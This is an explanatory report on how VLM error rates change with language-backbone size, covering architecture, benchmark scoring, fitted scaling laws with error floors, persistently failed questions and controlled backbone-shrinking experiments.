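# Do Larger Vision-Language Models Make Fewer Errors?

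## What is scaled, and what counts as an error?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts both images and text and answers in text. People use VLMs to read charts and scanned documents, describe photographs, and answer questions about medical images or street scenes. Developers usually release a VLM in several sizes under one name, called a model family. The sizes range from about one billion to several hundred billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Larger models cost more to run, and buyers generally expect them to make fewer mistakes. To test that expectation, we need to know which part of the model grows and how researchers count mistakes.

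### From image to answer

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a kitchen table and asks how many cups are on it, with four answers to choose from. Most VLMs pass the request through a vision encoder, a connector and a language backbone.

The vision encoder turns an image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual method. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches, converts each patch into a vector, and then adjusts each vector using the others, so that the vector for the rim of a cup also carries some information about the table around it. In InternVL3.5, a model family from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, an image 448 pixels square becomes a grid of 32 by 32 patches, or 1,024 vectors (*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, 2026).

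The connector is a small network that converts these vectors into the form the language backbone accepts, and it usually reduces their number. InternVL3.5 merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one, which leaves 256 vectors, called visual tokens, to pass to the backbone. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same merging in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models.

The language backbone is a large language model and holds most of the parameters. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, the visual tokens go into the backbone's context next to the words of the question. The backbone then generates its answer one token at a time, each depending on the image, the question and the text so far. For the cups, the whole answer may be a single letter. In LLaMA-3.2, according to *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025),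 the image instead enters through separate attention layers spread through the backbone and takes up no room in the prompt.

The backbone receives the image only as visual tokens, so if no token preserves a small cup in the background, a larger backbone cannot recover it, though more tokens might. InternVL can split a large image into tiles and encode each one separately, so that ten tiles yield 2,560 tokens. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Error Yields to Scale* that one high-resolution image can become thousands of visual tokens, far more than the question takes up. The backbone also has knowledge from earlier training. The Qwen team built Qwen3-VL on language models already trained on text, and such a backbone can produce a plausible number of cups for a kitchen table without any photograph.

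### Which part grows

A label such as "8B" means roughly eight billion parameters. *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives a parameter breakdown for each of the nine sizes in its model family. Six are shown below, in billions.

| Model | Vision encoder | Language backbone | Total | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | all |
| 8B | 0.3 | 8.2 | 8.5 | all |
| 14B | 0.3 | 14.8 | 15.1 | all |
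| 30B-A3B | 0.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 | about 3 |
| 38B | 5.5 | 32.8 | 38.4 | all |
| 241B-A28B | 5.5 | 235.1 | 240.7 | about 28 |

From the smallest InternVL model to the largest, the backbone grows almost 300-fold. The encoder stays at 0.3 billion parameters up to and including the 30B-A3B model, then becomes eighteen times larger in the 38B. In Qwen3-VL, the encoder grows only from 0.3 to 0.4 billion, and in Google's Gemma 3 every size shares one encoder. Scaling a VLM therefore mostly means enlarging its language backbone, and Zhao and colleagues count only the backbone's parameters when they measure size. Some evidence suggests that a small encoder is not a great handicap. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) found an encoder of 0.4 billion parameters comparable to one of 1.7 billion when the backbone had 6.4 billion. That result comes from only one training recipe, though, so it does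 not rule out the larger encoder as a cause when InternVL's 14B and 38B models behave differently.

The last column of the table needs explaining. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into many parallel blocks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *Theia* (2026) reports that the router in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B activates 9 of 256 experts, so about 3 billion of the model's 35 billion parameters process any one token. The model's name gives the total first and the active count after the "A". The total determines how much memory the model needs and how much information it can store, while the active count determines how much computation each token requires.

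"Larger" can be ambiguous. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B has nearly four times as many total parameters as the dense Qwen3-VL-8B, but fewer than half as many active ones. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 models from four families, ranking them by total parameters and then, sensibly, repeating the analysis with active parameters.

All 19 models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Saxena and colleagues left out closed models because nobody outside the companies knows their sizes. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size. Closed models do come in tiers, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and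 colleagues, 2026) assembled a benchmark from the harder and cleaner questions of 18 older ones, on which Pro scored 66.8 out of 100 and Flash-Lite 52.7. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this large gap comes from size and how much from training.

Restricting the evidence to open-weight models excludes the strongest models. The best open-weight model in the same test scored 55.2. Publishing a model's weights also does not mean disclosing how it was trained. Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models but scored only 26 of 100 on the Stanford index.

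### How researchers count errors

The error rate is the share of questions that a model answers wrongly, or one minus its accuracy. How easy it is to tell whether an answer is wrong depends on the form of the question.

Multiple-choice and yes/no questions are the simplest to score because a program can compare the model's answer with the key. For short open answers, Saxena and colleagues matched the exact words or the number, and had another model, GPT-5.4, judge the unclear responses (0.4% of the total). A free description of an image has no single right answer, so human or automatic graders check its claims for hallucinations, which are statements about things the image does not show. A model can keep its hallucination count low by describing very little, so a low count does not mean the same thing as a low error rate on fixed questions.

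Guessing distorts the first two formats. A random choice among four options is right 25% of the time and a random yes or no 50% of the time, while open-ended questions, as *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) puts it, "have no chance level". A simple model shows the effect. Let *k* be the share of questions a VLM can really solve and *m* the number of options, and suppose it picks at random on the rest. Then

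accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*.

An accuracy of 80% with four options then corresponds to *k* = 73%. On yes/no questions, the same accuracy corresponds to only 60%, so the model could not solve 40% of the questions, twice its apparent error rate. Guessing also shrinks the differences between model sizes. If a larger model can solve ten more questions in every hundred, its accuracy rises by 7.5 points with four options and by 5 points on a yes/no test. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026) uses a correction from educational testing that subtracts the expected gain from guessing, so that random guessing scores about zero. Zhao and colleagues and Saxena and colleagues both use uncorrected accuracy, as is normal, so their percentages are not comparable across question formats.

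Models score above chance on questions they cannot solve, because the wording contains clues to the answer. Yuan and colleagues withheld the images from five models and still measured an average accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a test about school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of university subjects. Many studies of model size use both tests, including that of Saxena and colleagues. A larger backbone that knows more biology could score higher on either test without reading diagrams any better. Benchmarks can avoid this flaw. On *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), which asks about first-person video, a text-only model with 8 billion parameters scored 23.8%, where chance is 25%.

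Even the punctuation of the answer options can affect a model's score. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the same questions in 48 formats that differ only in how the options are labelled and separated: capital letters or numerals, dots or brackets, commas or line breaks. On V*Bench, a test of small details in large images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranged from 72.7% to 81.7% and the 32B version from 78.9% to 81.5%. The larger model averaged about three points higher, but the smaller one scored higher in 7 of the 48 formats. A gap of a point or two between sizes is therefore weak evidence if a study uses only one format.

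Some errors are caused by defects in the benchmark. Yuan and colleagues found 695 questions, in a pool of 23,250, that none of twelve models ever answered correctly. They checked these by hand and judged 27.8% to be defective, because the official answer was wrong, the question was ambiguous or the scoring program could not recognise a right answer. Such questions count as errors for models of every size, so they can keep a model's error rate above zero.

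### The same score with different errors

Take 100 questions. A small model answers 80 correctly and a larger one 85. The five-point gain is compatible with quite different histories:

| | Both right | Only larger right | Only smaller right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model fixes 5 errors, adds none | 80 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Larger model fixes 15 errors, adds 10 | 70 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

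In the upper row, a user who replaces the small model loses no correct answers. In the lower row, ten questions that the small model answered correctly now get a wrong answer, and a user who had learned to trust it on those questions has no warning. The overall scores are 80 and 85 in both rows. A flip is a question that one model answers correctly and the other incorrectly, and counting flips requires comparing the models question by question.

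Two models with nearly equal accuracy can still differ on many questions. On the 412 surveying and mapping questions of the MMMU test, Saxena and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B scored 1.2 percentage points higher than Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, practically a tie. Yet on 103 questions only one of the two models was right, the 4B model on 54 of them and the 30B-A3B model on the other 49.

However, guessing also produces flips. Two models that choose at random among four options will each be right where the other is wrong on about 19% of questions. On 412 such questions, that makes about 77 flips in each direction with no difference in ability. A large number of flips therefore does not prove that the larger model has lost a skill. A clear imbalance within one kind of question is better evidence, which is why Saxena and colleagues subtract the flips in one direction from those in the other.

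### Four meanings of "reliable"

The claim that a bigger model is more reliable can mean several things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

The plainest meaning of "fewer errors" is fewer errors on average. Benchmark scores measure this average, which is useful to a user whose questions resemble the mix in the benchmark.

A higher average score does not establish the stronger claim that the larger model makes fewer errors in every kind of task. Yuan and colleagues report nearly the same average over seven areas for Qwen3.5-9B (46.8) and Qwen3.5-27B (47.3). But the 27B model scores almost ten points higher in science and mathematics (46.6 against 37.1) and ten points lower in diagrams and text reading (55.4 against 65.5). For digitising invoices, the diagrams and text reading score is more relevant than the average.

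Reliability can also mean that people can predict the errors. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) takes this view in a study of text-only models, using addition as an example. Early models failed at simple sums, so nobody used them as calculators and nobody came to harm. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, so people began to rely on them, but they could still fail at 3913 plus 92. Accuracy had improved, but it had become harder to tell when the models were safe to use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, and notes that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails on identifiable tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. A VLM that makes half as many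 mistakes as another may need more supervision if its mistakes are scattered over counting cups and reading labels, while the other always miscounts cups but never misreads a label.

Finally, a model may be reliable in that it signals doubt when it is wrong. Ordinary accuracy does not measure this, because it counts both "I cannot tell from this photograph" and a confident wrong number as errors. Zhou and colleagues therefore sort answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, and Rabanser and colleagues test whether the confidence a system states matches its success. Suppose a model gets 15 of the 100 questions wrong and attaches low confidence to 12 of those, with few false alarms. A reviewer can then check only the low-confidence answers and miss three errors. If the model states the same high confidence throughout, the reviewer has to check all 100 answers.

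## How fast do errors fall as the language backbone grows, and where do they stop falling?

Researchers describe the effect of model size with scaling laws, which are equations fitted to the performance of models of many sizes. A scaling law quantifies how quickly errors fall as a model grows. Many also include a constant for the level that errors approach but never fall below. Researchers first used this method on text-only models.

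### Earlier scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of text it wasn't trained on. The loss fell in proportion to 1/*N*^0.076, where *N* is the number of parameters. Each doubling of *N* therefore cuts the loss by about 5% (2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95), whether the model grows from 10 million parameters to 20 million or from 500 million to a billion.

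That equation has no constant, so the loss it predicts would eventually reach zero, which Kaplan and colleagues knew to be impossible. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) added a constant and fitted the new equation to models of images, video, mathematics and image-text pairs. They called the constant the irreducible loss and the rest the reducible loss. A model whose loss is close to this constant can still improve on other measures. When they retrained their image models to classify photographs, the classification error kept falling with size even after the loss on generating images had nearly reached its constant.

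*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper, trained over 400 language models. It modeled the loss as the sum of a constant, a term that shrinks with model size, and a term that shrinks with the amount of training text. The exponent for model size was 0.34, according to *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), more than four times Kaplan's. The two exponents are not directly comparable, because a curve that levels off at a constant has to fall faster before that to fit the same measurements. A fit with a larger constant therefore tends to have a larger exponent.

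Later work extended these laws to mixed data. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023) drew on more than 250 experiments with seven kinds of data and added a term for how much the kinds help or hinder one another. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) fits separate curves for text and for multimodal data. Both papers are mainly useful for deciding how to allocate training compute. Their laws predict loss, and a given drop in loss does not always reduce wrong answers by the same amount.

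Other researchers measured performance on tasks directly, at first with contrastive models, which score how well a caption matches an image. These models cannot write answers, so this report does not count them as VLMs. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) found power laws for tasks such as classification and retrieval. It also found that two sets of models with identical architectures and similar training recipes scaled differently, and attributed the difference to their training data. An exponent is therefore specific to the models and training data it was measured on.

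*UniBench* (Al-Tahan, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) tested 59 contrastive models on 53 benchmarks. Making a model eleven times larger, with the training data held fixed, improved performance by 17.4% on most types of benchmark, including object recognition, but by only 3.41% on tests of reasoning and of relations between objects. All 59 models were worse at reading handwritten digits than a simple two-layer network, which gets 99% right. However, the largest model in the size comparison had only a billion parameters, and the typical model scored barely above chance on several of the reasoning tests. Scores that stay near chance as models grow may only mean that every model was too weak for the test.

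One proposed cause of that flat line is the training data. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) argues that people writing captions leave out whatever the picture makes obvious. Someone who posts a photo from a match writes "at the game today!" without counting the 37 people standing behind the field. On this account, a larger model trained on more such captions still gets little practice at counting.

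Li, Goyal and colleagues (2024) measured this for VLMs in *Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters*. They attached language backbones of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to the same vision encoder and trained every combination the same way. Averaging the error over nine benchmarks, they found an exponent of 0.077 for backbone size. This is coincidentally close to Kaplan's value, so a doubling again removes about 5% of the reducible error. A curve fitted to the models of up to 7 billion parameters predicted the 14-billion model's error to within 2%. Because little besides the backbone varied, this is unusually clean evidence that a larger backbone helps. But they used a single older series of backbones and 336-pixel images, which are too small to show fine print or a distant road sign.

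### A law for high-resolution images

Zhao and colleagues took 26 finished models as their developers had released them. Their sample covers two series from the QwenVL family, Qwen2.5-VL (3B to 72B) and Qwen3-VL (2B to 32B), and three from the InternVL family, InternVL2.5, InternVL3 and InternVL3.5 (each 1B to 38B). The models answered multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks built on large images:

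- HR-Bench asks about small details in photographs of 4K and 8K resolution.
- MME-RealWorld covers charts, street scenes, satellite images and surveillance footage.
- TreeBench asks about small objects in cluttered scenes and how they relate.
- V*Bench is the small-detail test described earlier.

The researchers resized every image to several fixed sizes, from 224 to 2,048 pixels on the longer edge, and also to 4,096 pixels for HR-Bench. They tested 650 settings, each combining one model, one benchmark and one image size, and obtained 536,781 usable evaluations.

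To these they fitted what they call the Separable Law:

*L*(*N*, *R*) = *e* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*R*^β

*L* is the error rate, *N* is the size of the language backbone in parameters, and *R* is the number of visual tokens it receives. The constant *e* is the error floor, the error rate that would remain if both *N* and *R* grew without limit. *A*/*N*^α is the part of the error that a larger backbone reduces. The coefficient *A* sets how big that part is, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as *N* grows. Similarly, *B*/*R*^β is the part that more visual tokens reduce, with *B* setting its size and β setting how quickly it shrinks.

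The Separable Law adds its terms, so a larger backbone doesn't reduce the visual part of the error. For example, if a VLM misreads a number plate because the image is too coarse, a larger backbone won't help. By contrast, the law that Li and colleagues used multiplies the backbone and token terms, so a larger backbone removes the same share of all reducible error.

Zhao and colleagues tested their form against four others, with the exponents shared across all benchmarks and series. The squared error measures how far a fitted curve lies from the data. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) also penalises extra parameters, and lower values are better.

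| Form | Parameters | Squared error, against Separable | BIC, against Separable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | 62 | – | – |
| Multiplicative, as in Li and colleagues | 42 | +53.2% | +147.8 |
| Separable plus an interaction term | 83 | −3.1% | +115.2 |
| Constant elasticity (one resource can replace the other) | 42 | +73.9% | +230.3 |
| *p*-norm (can let the scarcer resource set the error) | 63 | +56.8% | +298.7 |

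Much of the multiplicative law's worse fit comes from sharing exponents. When each combination of series and benchmark has its own exponents, the multiplicative law's squared error is only 15.2% higher than the additive law's, though it still fits worse in 19 of 20 cases. The additive law describes these data better, but by a smaller margin than the table suggests.

For the main results, they fitted the Separable Law separately to each of those 20 combinations. The fits explain about 90% of the variation in error across the 650 settings (pooled *R*² of 0.898). The residuals have a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points, which is fairly good for a five-parameter curve but large compared with the gain from a single step up in size. The residuals also show a slight pattern, with the law overestimating error where it is lowest, by 3.7 points on average, and underestimating it where it is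 highest.

The weakest fits are the three for InternVL on V*Bench, with *R*² between 0.51 and 0.59. InternVL cuts most images into the same number of tiles whatever their size, so *R* varies too little to fit the law well. When the researchers replaced the token count with the number of pixels the model effectively receives, all three *R*² values rose above 0.93.

### What a larger backbone buys

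The median α is 0.19 for InternVL and 0.59 for QwenVL. Growing the backbone by a factor *g* multiplies the backbone term by *g*^−α, which gives the following:

| | InternVL (α = 0.19) | QwenVL (α = 0.59) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the backbone removes | 12% | 34% |
| A tenfold increase removes | 35% | 74% |
| Growth needed to halve the term | 38-fold | 3.2-fold |

Suppose the backbone term accounts for 20 points of a model's error. At the InternVL rate, doubling the backbone reduces that term to 17.5 points, and reducing it to 10 takes a 38-fold increase, roughly the difference between a 1B model and a 38B one. At the QwenVL rate, a single doubling reduces it to 13.3 points.

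These percentages apply only to the backbone term, which is much larger for one family than for the other. The next table shows the size of that term on HR-Bench in percentage points of error, calculated from the fitted values at backbone sizes within the range that Zhao and colleagues measured.

| Backbone term on HR-Bench | 2B | 6.6B | 13.2B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 (α = 0.183) | 32.6 | 26.2 | 23.1 | 19.6 |
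| Qwen3-VL (α = 0.756) | 8.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Qwen3-VL's exponent is four times as large, but going from 2B to 32B cuts its error by about 8 points, compared with 13 for InternVL3, because its backbone term is small to begin with. Most of its fitted error is visual. At about 1,100 visual tokens per image, the token term is 34 points, and increasing *N* does not reduce it. So at a fixed image resolution, a larger model alone would not bring error below about 34% on this benchmark, even though the fitted floor *e* is 0.1%.

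Both medians are uncertain. The InternVL median comes from twelve fits, with exponents from 0.057 to 1.262. Halving the backbone term would take a backbone less than twice as large at the highest exponent, but about 190,000 times as large at the lowest. The QwenVL median uses only five of the eight fits. In the other three, α stopped at 10, the highest value the search allowed, and including them raises the median to 0.78.

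Each QwenVL fit uses just four backbone sizes. The researchers resampled the images 500 times to see how much the exponent α would vary, and for Qwen2.5-VL the 95% range reached the limit of 10 on all four benchmarks. The data therefore put almost no upper bound on α for that series.

The families "agree on capacity", as Zhao and colleagues write, only in comparison with the visual exponents, which differ by a factor of more than ten. Exponents of 0.19 and 0.59 would mean very different reductions in error from a larger model, but the intervals are too wide to tell whether the families truly differ. Larger models within a series may also have a different vision encoder or training recipe, so α includes the effects of those changes too.

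### Where the fitted curves flatten

In 12 of the 20 fits, the floor *e* was 0.001, the lowest value the search allowed. Taken literally, these fits imply that error would fall almost to zero with a large enough model and enough visual tokens. The other eight floors range from 0.01 to 0.50.

A fitted error floor means little on its own, as two InternVL series on MME-RealWorld show. On the same questions, InternVL2.5 has a floor of 0.001 and an exponent of 0.058, while InternVL3.5 has a floor of 0.46 and an exponent of 1.203. Without the visual term, the two curves predict similar errors across the measured sizes, at 59% and 54% for a 1B backbone and 48% and 46% for a 38B one. They separate clearly only far beyond those sizes, with InternVL2.5 at 39% and InternVL3.5 still at 46% at a trillion parameters. Reducing the InternVL2.5 backbone term to 10 points would take a model hundreds of billions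 of times larger than any in the study, so its near-zero floor has no practical meaning.

Over a limited range of model sizes, a slow decline towards zero looks much like a fast decline towards a high floor. The same trade-off between floor and exponent separated the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws. Resampling does not expose this problem because it varies the images but keeps the same six model sizes, so it gives a narrow range of 0.44 to 0.48 for InternVL3.5's floor.

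The estimated floor depends on the limits placed on the exponents. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the fits with both exponents capped at 3 instead of 10, the overall fit got worse and the InternVL3.5 floor on MME-RealWorld dropped from 0.46 to 0.38. The change came from the visual exponent, which had been at the cap of 10 in nine of the twelve InternVL fits.

Averages over many fits are somewhat more informative. The researchers split each benchmark into perception questions, such as what colour a shirt is, and reasoning questions, such as which of two objects is nearer to a third. This gave 40 new fits. The mean floor was 0.155 for reasoning and 0.073 for perception. It was higher for reasoning in all five series, though by only 0.013 in InternVL3.5. A minority of fits produces the difference, since the median floor is 0.001 for both kinds of question. Floors of 0.20 or more appeared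 in 5 of 15 reasoning fits and 5 of 25 perception fits, mostly on TreeBench reasoning and on MME-RealWorld.

A finer division complicates the picture. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every question with one of six skills and one of six kinds of scene, and Zhao and colleagues fitted the law to the 33 pairings with enough data. These are the mean floors by skill:

| Skill | Mean fitted floor |
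|---|---|
| Attribute recognition | 0.432 |
| Counting | 0.250 |
| Scene reasoning | 0.228 |
| Spatial relation | 0.213 |
| Object identification | 0.044 |
| Text reading | 0.001 |

Attribute recognition, which asks about simple properties such as colour or material, has the highest mean error floor, so the persistent errors are not confined to questions that need multi-step reasoning. Skill accounts for 37% of the variation among the 33 floors, and scene type accounts for 8%. The ordering held in about 82% of resamples, so it is likely but not certain.

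The worst pairing by far is scene reasoning on aerial and satellite images, with an error floor of 0.780. Random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time with four options and 80% with five, so the models do about as well as guessing. The fitted coefficient *A* is zero, so backbone size made no measurable difference, and the visual exponent is at its lower limit. It is unclear from these results whether the models have reached a permanent barrier or have not begun to learn the task.

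### Questions that stay wrong

The fits so far describe averages over many questions. Henighan and colleagues had found that the loss on single images fell with model size in the same way as the average, and expected the same of other data. Zhao and colleagues found something else. They followed each question through all the model sizes and image sizes of one series, calling the record a trajectory. Five series and 3,978 questions gave 19,890 trajectories, which they sorted by average accuracy:

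| Group | Average accuracy | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | above 0.90 | 20.0% |
| Responsive to scale | 0.20 to 0.90 | 49.4% |
| Persistently wrong | below 0.20 | 30.7% |

They also recorded the probability each model gave to the correct option. Between the quarter of settings with the least computation and the quarter with the most, that probability rose by 0.239 in the responsive group and by 0.014 in the persistently wrong one. The small rise in the persistently wrong group combines gains and losses, with 32.1% of trajectories gaining more than 0.05 and 27.8% losing more than 0.05. *Stable Curves, Unstable Items* (2026) reports a similar pattern for video models, with gains on some questions offsetting losses on others as computation grows.

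The persistently wrong group included 42.2% of reasoning questions and 26.5% of perception questions. It included about 40% of the questions in MME-RealWorld and TreeBench, and 20% or less of those in HR-Bench and V*Bench.

Zhao and colleagues call this group "ceiling bound" and conclude that about a third of questions stay wrong at every size they tested. That slightly overstates the result, because the cut-off applies to an average that includes 1B models given images shrunk to 224 pixels. A QwenVL series was typically tested on each question in 24 settings, and a question could stay in the group even if the series answered it correctly in four of them.

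The researchers' more informative check covered the quarter of settings with the most computation, where 85.3% of the persistently wrong trajectories were still below 0.20 and only 6.6% had reached 0.50. Even the best models in the study still cannot reliably answer most of these questions. The check also implies that about another 8% of trajectories had a higher average but fell below 0.20 in these settings, which suggests that some errors increase with scale. A later section examines these errors.

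Zhao and colleagues ruled out bad luck as the explanation for accuracies below 0.20, which are lower than the 25% expected from random guessing on a four-option question. A series guessing at random on 24 settings would fall below that cut-off about a quarter of the time. To test for this, they sorted the trajectories on half of the settings and measured accuracy on the other half. Random guessers would have returned to about 25% on the second half, but the persistently wrong group scored between 7% and 9%.

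The models consistently choose the same wrong options across sizes and resolutions. This can happen without any deep illusion, because the researchers had each model always output its most probable answer, so a model with no idea does not guess afresh each time. If a series could not see the relevant detail and always leaned towards the option that sounded most plausible, it would consistently get a quarter of four-option questions right and the rest wrong, without knowing any of the answers. Low accuracy here is good evidence of shared, systematic error, but weaker evidence that the questions are intrinsically hard.

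Some of the questions may also have wrong answer keys. Zhao and colleagues checked that the options matched the prompts and excluded 12 inconsistent questions from one analysis, but that check does not catch a wrong official answer. Yuan and colleagues' hand check of questions that no model could answer, described earlier, found 27.8% of them defective. A wrong key should affect every series alike, and only 18% of the questions were persistently wrong in all five. Those make up a little under three-fifths of the questions that a typical series persistently got wrong. At least one other series did better on the rest, so wrong keys are an unlikely explanation for them. If Yuan's rate applied to the 18%, about 5% of all questions would be defective, which is enough to affect a fitted floor but far too few to explain the whole 18%. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different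 pools of questions.

The answer format may account for more. The prompts asked for a single option letter, and the models could write at most 48 tokens, so they had almost no room to work through a problem before answering. This limit hardly matters for reading a sign, but it may matter a great deal for comparing several objects in a cluttered scene, and it could partly explain the higher error floors for reasoning.

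The share of questions that do not improve with scale depends on the definition. Zhao and colleagues tried a stricter one that requires low performance at the highest level of computation, little change from the lowest level, little change near the end and a nearly flat slope overall. The share of trajectories that qualified was 16% when measured by accuracy and 8.2% when measured by the probability of the correct option, adjusted for the number of options. Changing the thresholds moved the second figure between 3.5% and 15.5%. When the selection was repeated on separate halves of the settings, about two-thirds of the chosen trajectories qualified again. Some questions therefore do not improve with scale, but they probably make up closer to a tenth of the total than a third.

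The study also doesn't show that larger models will fail these questions. Only one of the 26 models had 72 billion parameters, and the InternVL models tested stopped at 38 billion, although InternVL3.5 also comes in a 241-billion version. When Zhao and colleagues left out a backbone size from the middle of a series and predicted its result from the others, they were typically off by 4.5 points. When they left out the smallest or largest size, they were typically off by 7.4 points. Predicting an end size extrapolates by only one step, whereas estimating the error floor extrapolates to an infinitely large backbone.

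## What do small models get wrong that larger ones get right?

The fitted curves show how many errors disappear as a model grows, but not which ones. *Downscaling Intelligence* (Endo and Yeung-Levy, 2025; presented at CVPR 2026) found in a controlled test that shrinking the backbone hurt visual abilities more than knowledge or reasoning, even though the vision encoder stayed the same. Earlier studies had disagreed about this. Some found that backbone size barely affected perception, while others found that reading text and charts depended on it heavily.

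### Shrinking only the backbone

Endo and Yeung-Levy trained four VLMs on the same data, with Qwen3 language models of 8, 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters as backbones. All four used the same vision encoder, SigLIP, and the same type of connector. After training the connector, the researchers trained each whole model on 574,000 single-image examples, then on a mixture of 309,000 multi-image and 150,000 single-image examples. The training data covered every task in the test, so a small model's failure on a task could not be due simply to a lack of training on it.

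This controls the visual input far better than comparing released models does, though not perfectly. The four encoders started out identical, but training also adjusted them, so they may have ended up slightly different.

Performance on most tasks fell only a little between 8B and 0.6B parameters. The big losses came on tasks that are almost entirely visual. Performance fell by 48% on grounding, which involves locating something in an image, such as the catcher in a baseball photo. It fell by 38% on NIGHTS, a perceptual similarity test that involves choosing which of two images looks more like a third. The losses were modest on ScienceQA, which tests science knowledge, and on GQA, which consists of general questions about photographs.

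Modest does not mean negligible, as the scores of the two smallest models on multiple-choice versions of six tests show:

| Test | 0.6B | 1.7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR-VQA (book covers) | 41.1 | 73.4 | 32.3 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 71.3 | 83.4 | 12.1 |
| ScienceQA | 67.9 | 76.2 | 8.3 |
| VQAv2 (questions about photographs) | 71.2 | 77.8 | 6.6 |
| GQA | 69.5 | 74.3 | 4.8 |
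| VizWiz (questions from blind people) | 74.5 | 75.8 | 1.3 |

The gaps between the two models are largest on the two tests of reading text. The smaller model also trails by eight points on ScienceQA, a wider gap than on three of the photograph tests, so a smaller backbone loses some ability on knowledge questions.

Endo and Yeung-Levy then checked whether the pattern held across all their datasets. For each one, they compared the loss from shrinking the backbone with the loss from removing the image from the 8B model's input. The relationship was roughly linear, and the more a task depended on the image, the more it lost from a smaller backbone.

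Part of that relationship would appear even if all visual skills declined equally, because tests that depend more on the image have more points to lose. Suppose the 8B model scores 80% on two tests, and without the image it scores 70% on one and 20% on the other. A small model that loses half of what the image contributes will drop 5 points on the first test and 30 on the second. The relationship is therefore good evidence that the losses are visual, but weaker evidence that some visual skills decline more than others.

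The exception was ImageNet, a test of naming the main object in a photograph. The smallest model did very well on it, even though the task cannot be done without the image. Endo and Yeung-Levy suggest that the task is perceptually simple. ImageNet also made up a large part of the training data.

### Separating perception from reasoning

A model that miscounts the red cups on a table may have failed to see one of them, or may have seen them all and added wrongly. To tell these failures apart, Endo and Yeung-Levy used an existing framework called Prism, which splits the work between two models:

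1. Qwen3-8B turns the question into an instruction about what to look for. It does this once per question, so every combination of models gets the same instruction.
2. A VLM, the perception module, receives the image and the instruction and writes a description.
3. A text-only Qwen3 model, the reasoning module, receives the description and the original question, but not the image, and chooses an answer.

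In one example, the question asks how many objects in an image remain after removing all the tiny shiny balls and all the purple objects. The perception module reports three tiny balls, of which only one is shiny. The reasoning module starts from ten objects, subtracts one shiny ball and one purple object, and answers eight. If the perception module had described all three balls as shiny, the reasoning module would have given a wrong answer even with correct subtraction.

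The researchers shrank each module in turn from 8B to 0.6B. They tested the combinations on multiple-choice versions of tasks from the training data ("in domain") and on MMStar, a separate benchmark of perception and reasoning ("out of domain"). On their conference poster, Endo and Yeung-Levy give these mean losses in accuracy, where 0.01 is one percentage point:

| Module reduced from 8B to 0.6B | In domain | Out of domain |
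|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Reasoning | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Perception therefore declines about as much as reasoning in smaller models. The differences between the rows are too small, and the two tasks too different, to show that perception declines more. Even on MMStar's logical reasoning questions, shrinking the perception module hurt performance about as much as shrinking the reasoning module, or more. On mathematics questions, however, shrinking the perception module caused little loss.

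Endo and Yeung-Levy found the same pattern in models they did not train. They repeated the MMStar test with two released model families, each of which uses the same vision encoder at the sizes compared. Reducing the perception module from 12B to 4B in Gemma 3 lowered the score by 5.3 points, and reducing it from 8B to 2B in InternVL2.5 lowered it by 4.3. The closest comparison among their own models, from 8B to 1.7B, showed a drop of 3.3.

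The design's main weakness is that the perception module has to describe the image in words. A model that perceives an image accurately but describes it badly will appear to have poor perception. In one failure that Endo and Yeung-Levy show, the task is to count the people playing guitar. The perception module describes two guitarists and a third musician "playing an instrument", so the reasoning module answers two instead of three.

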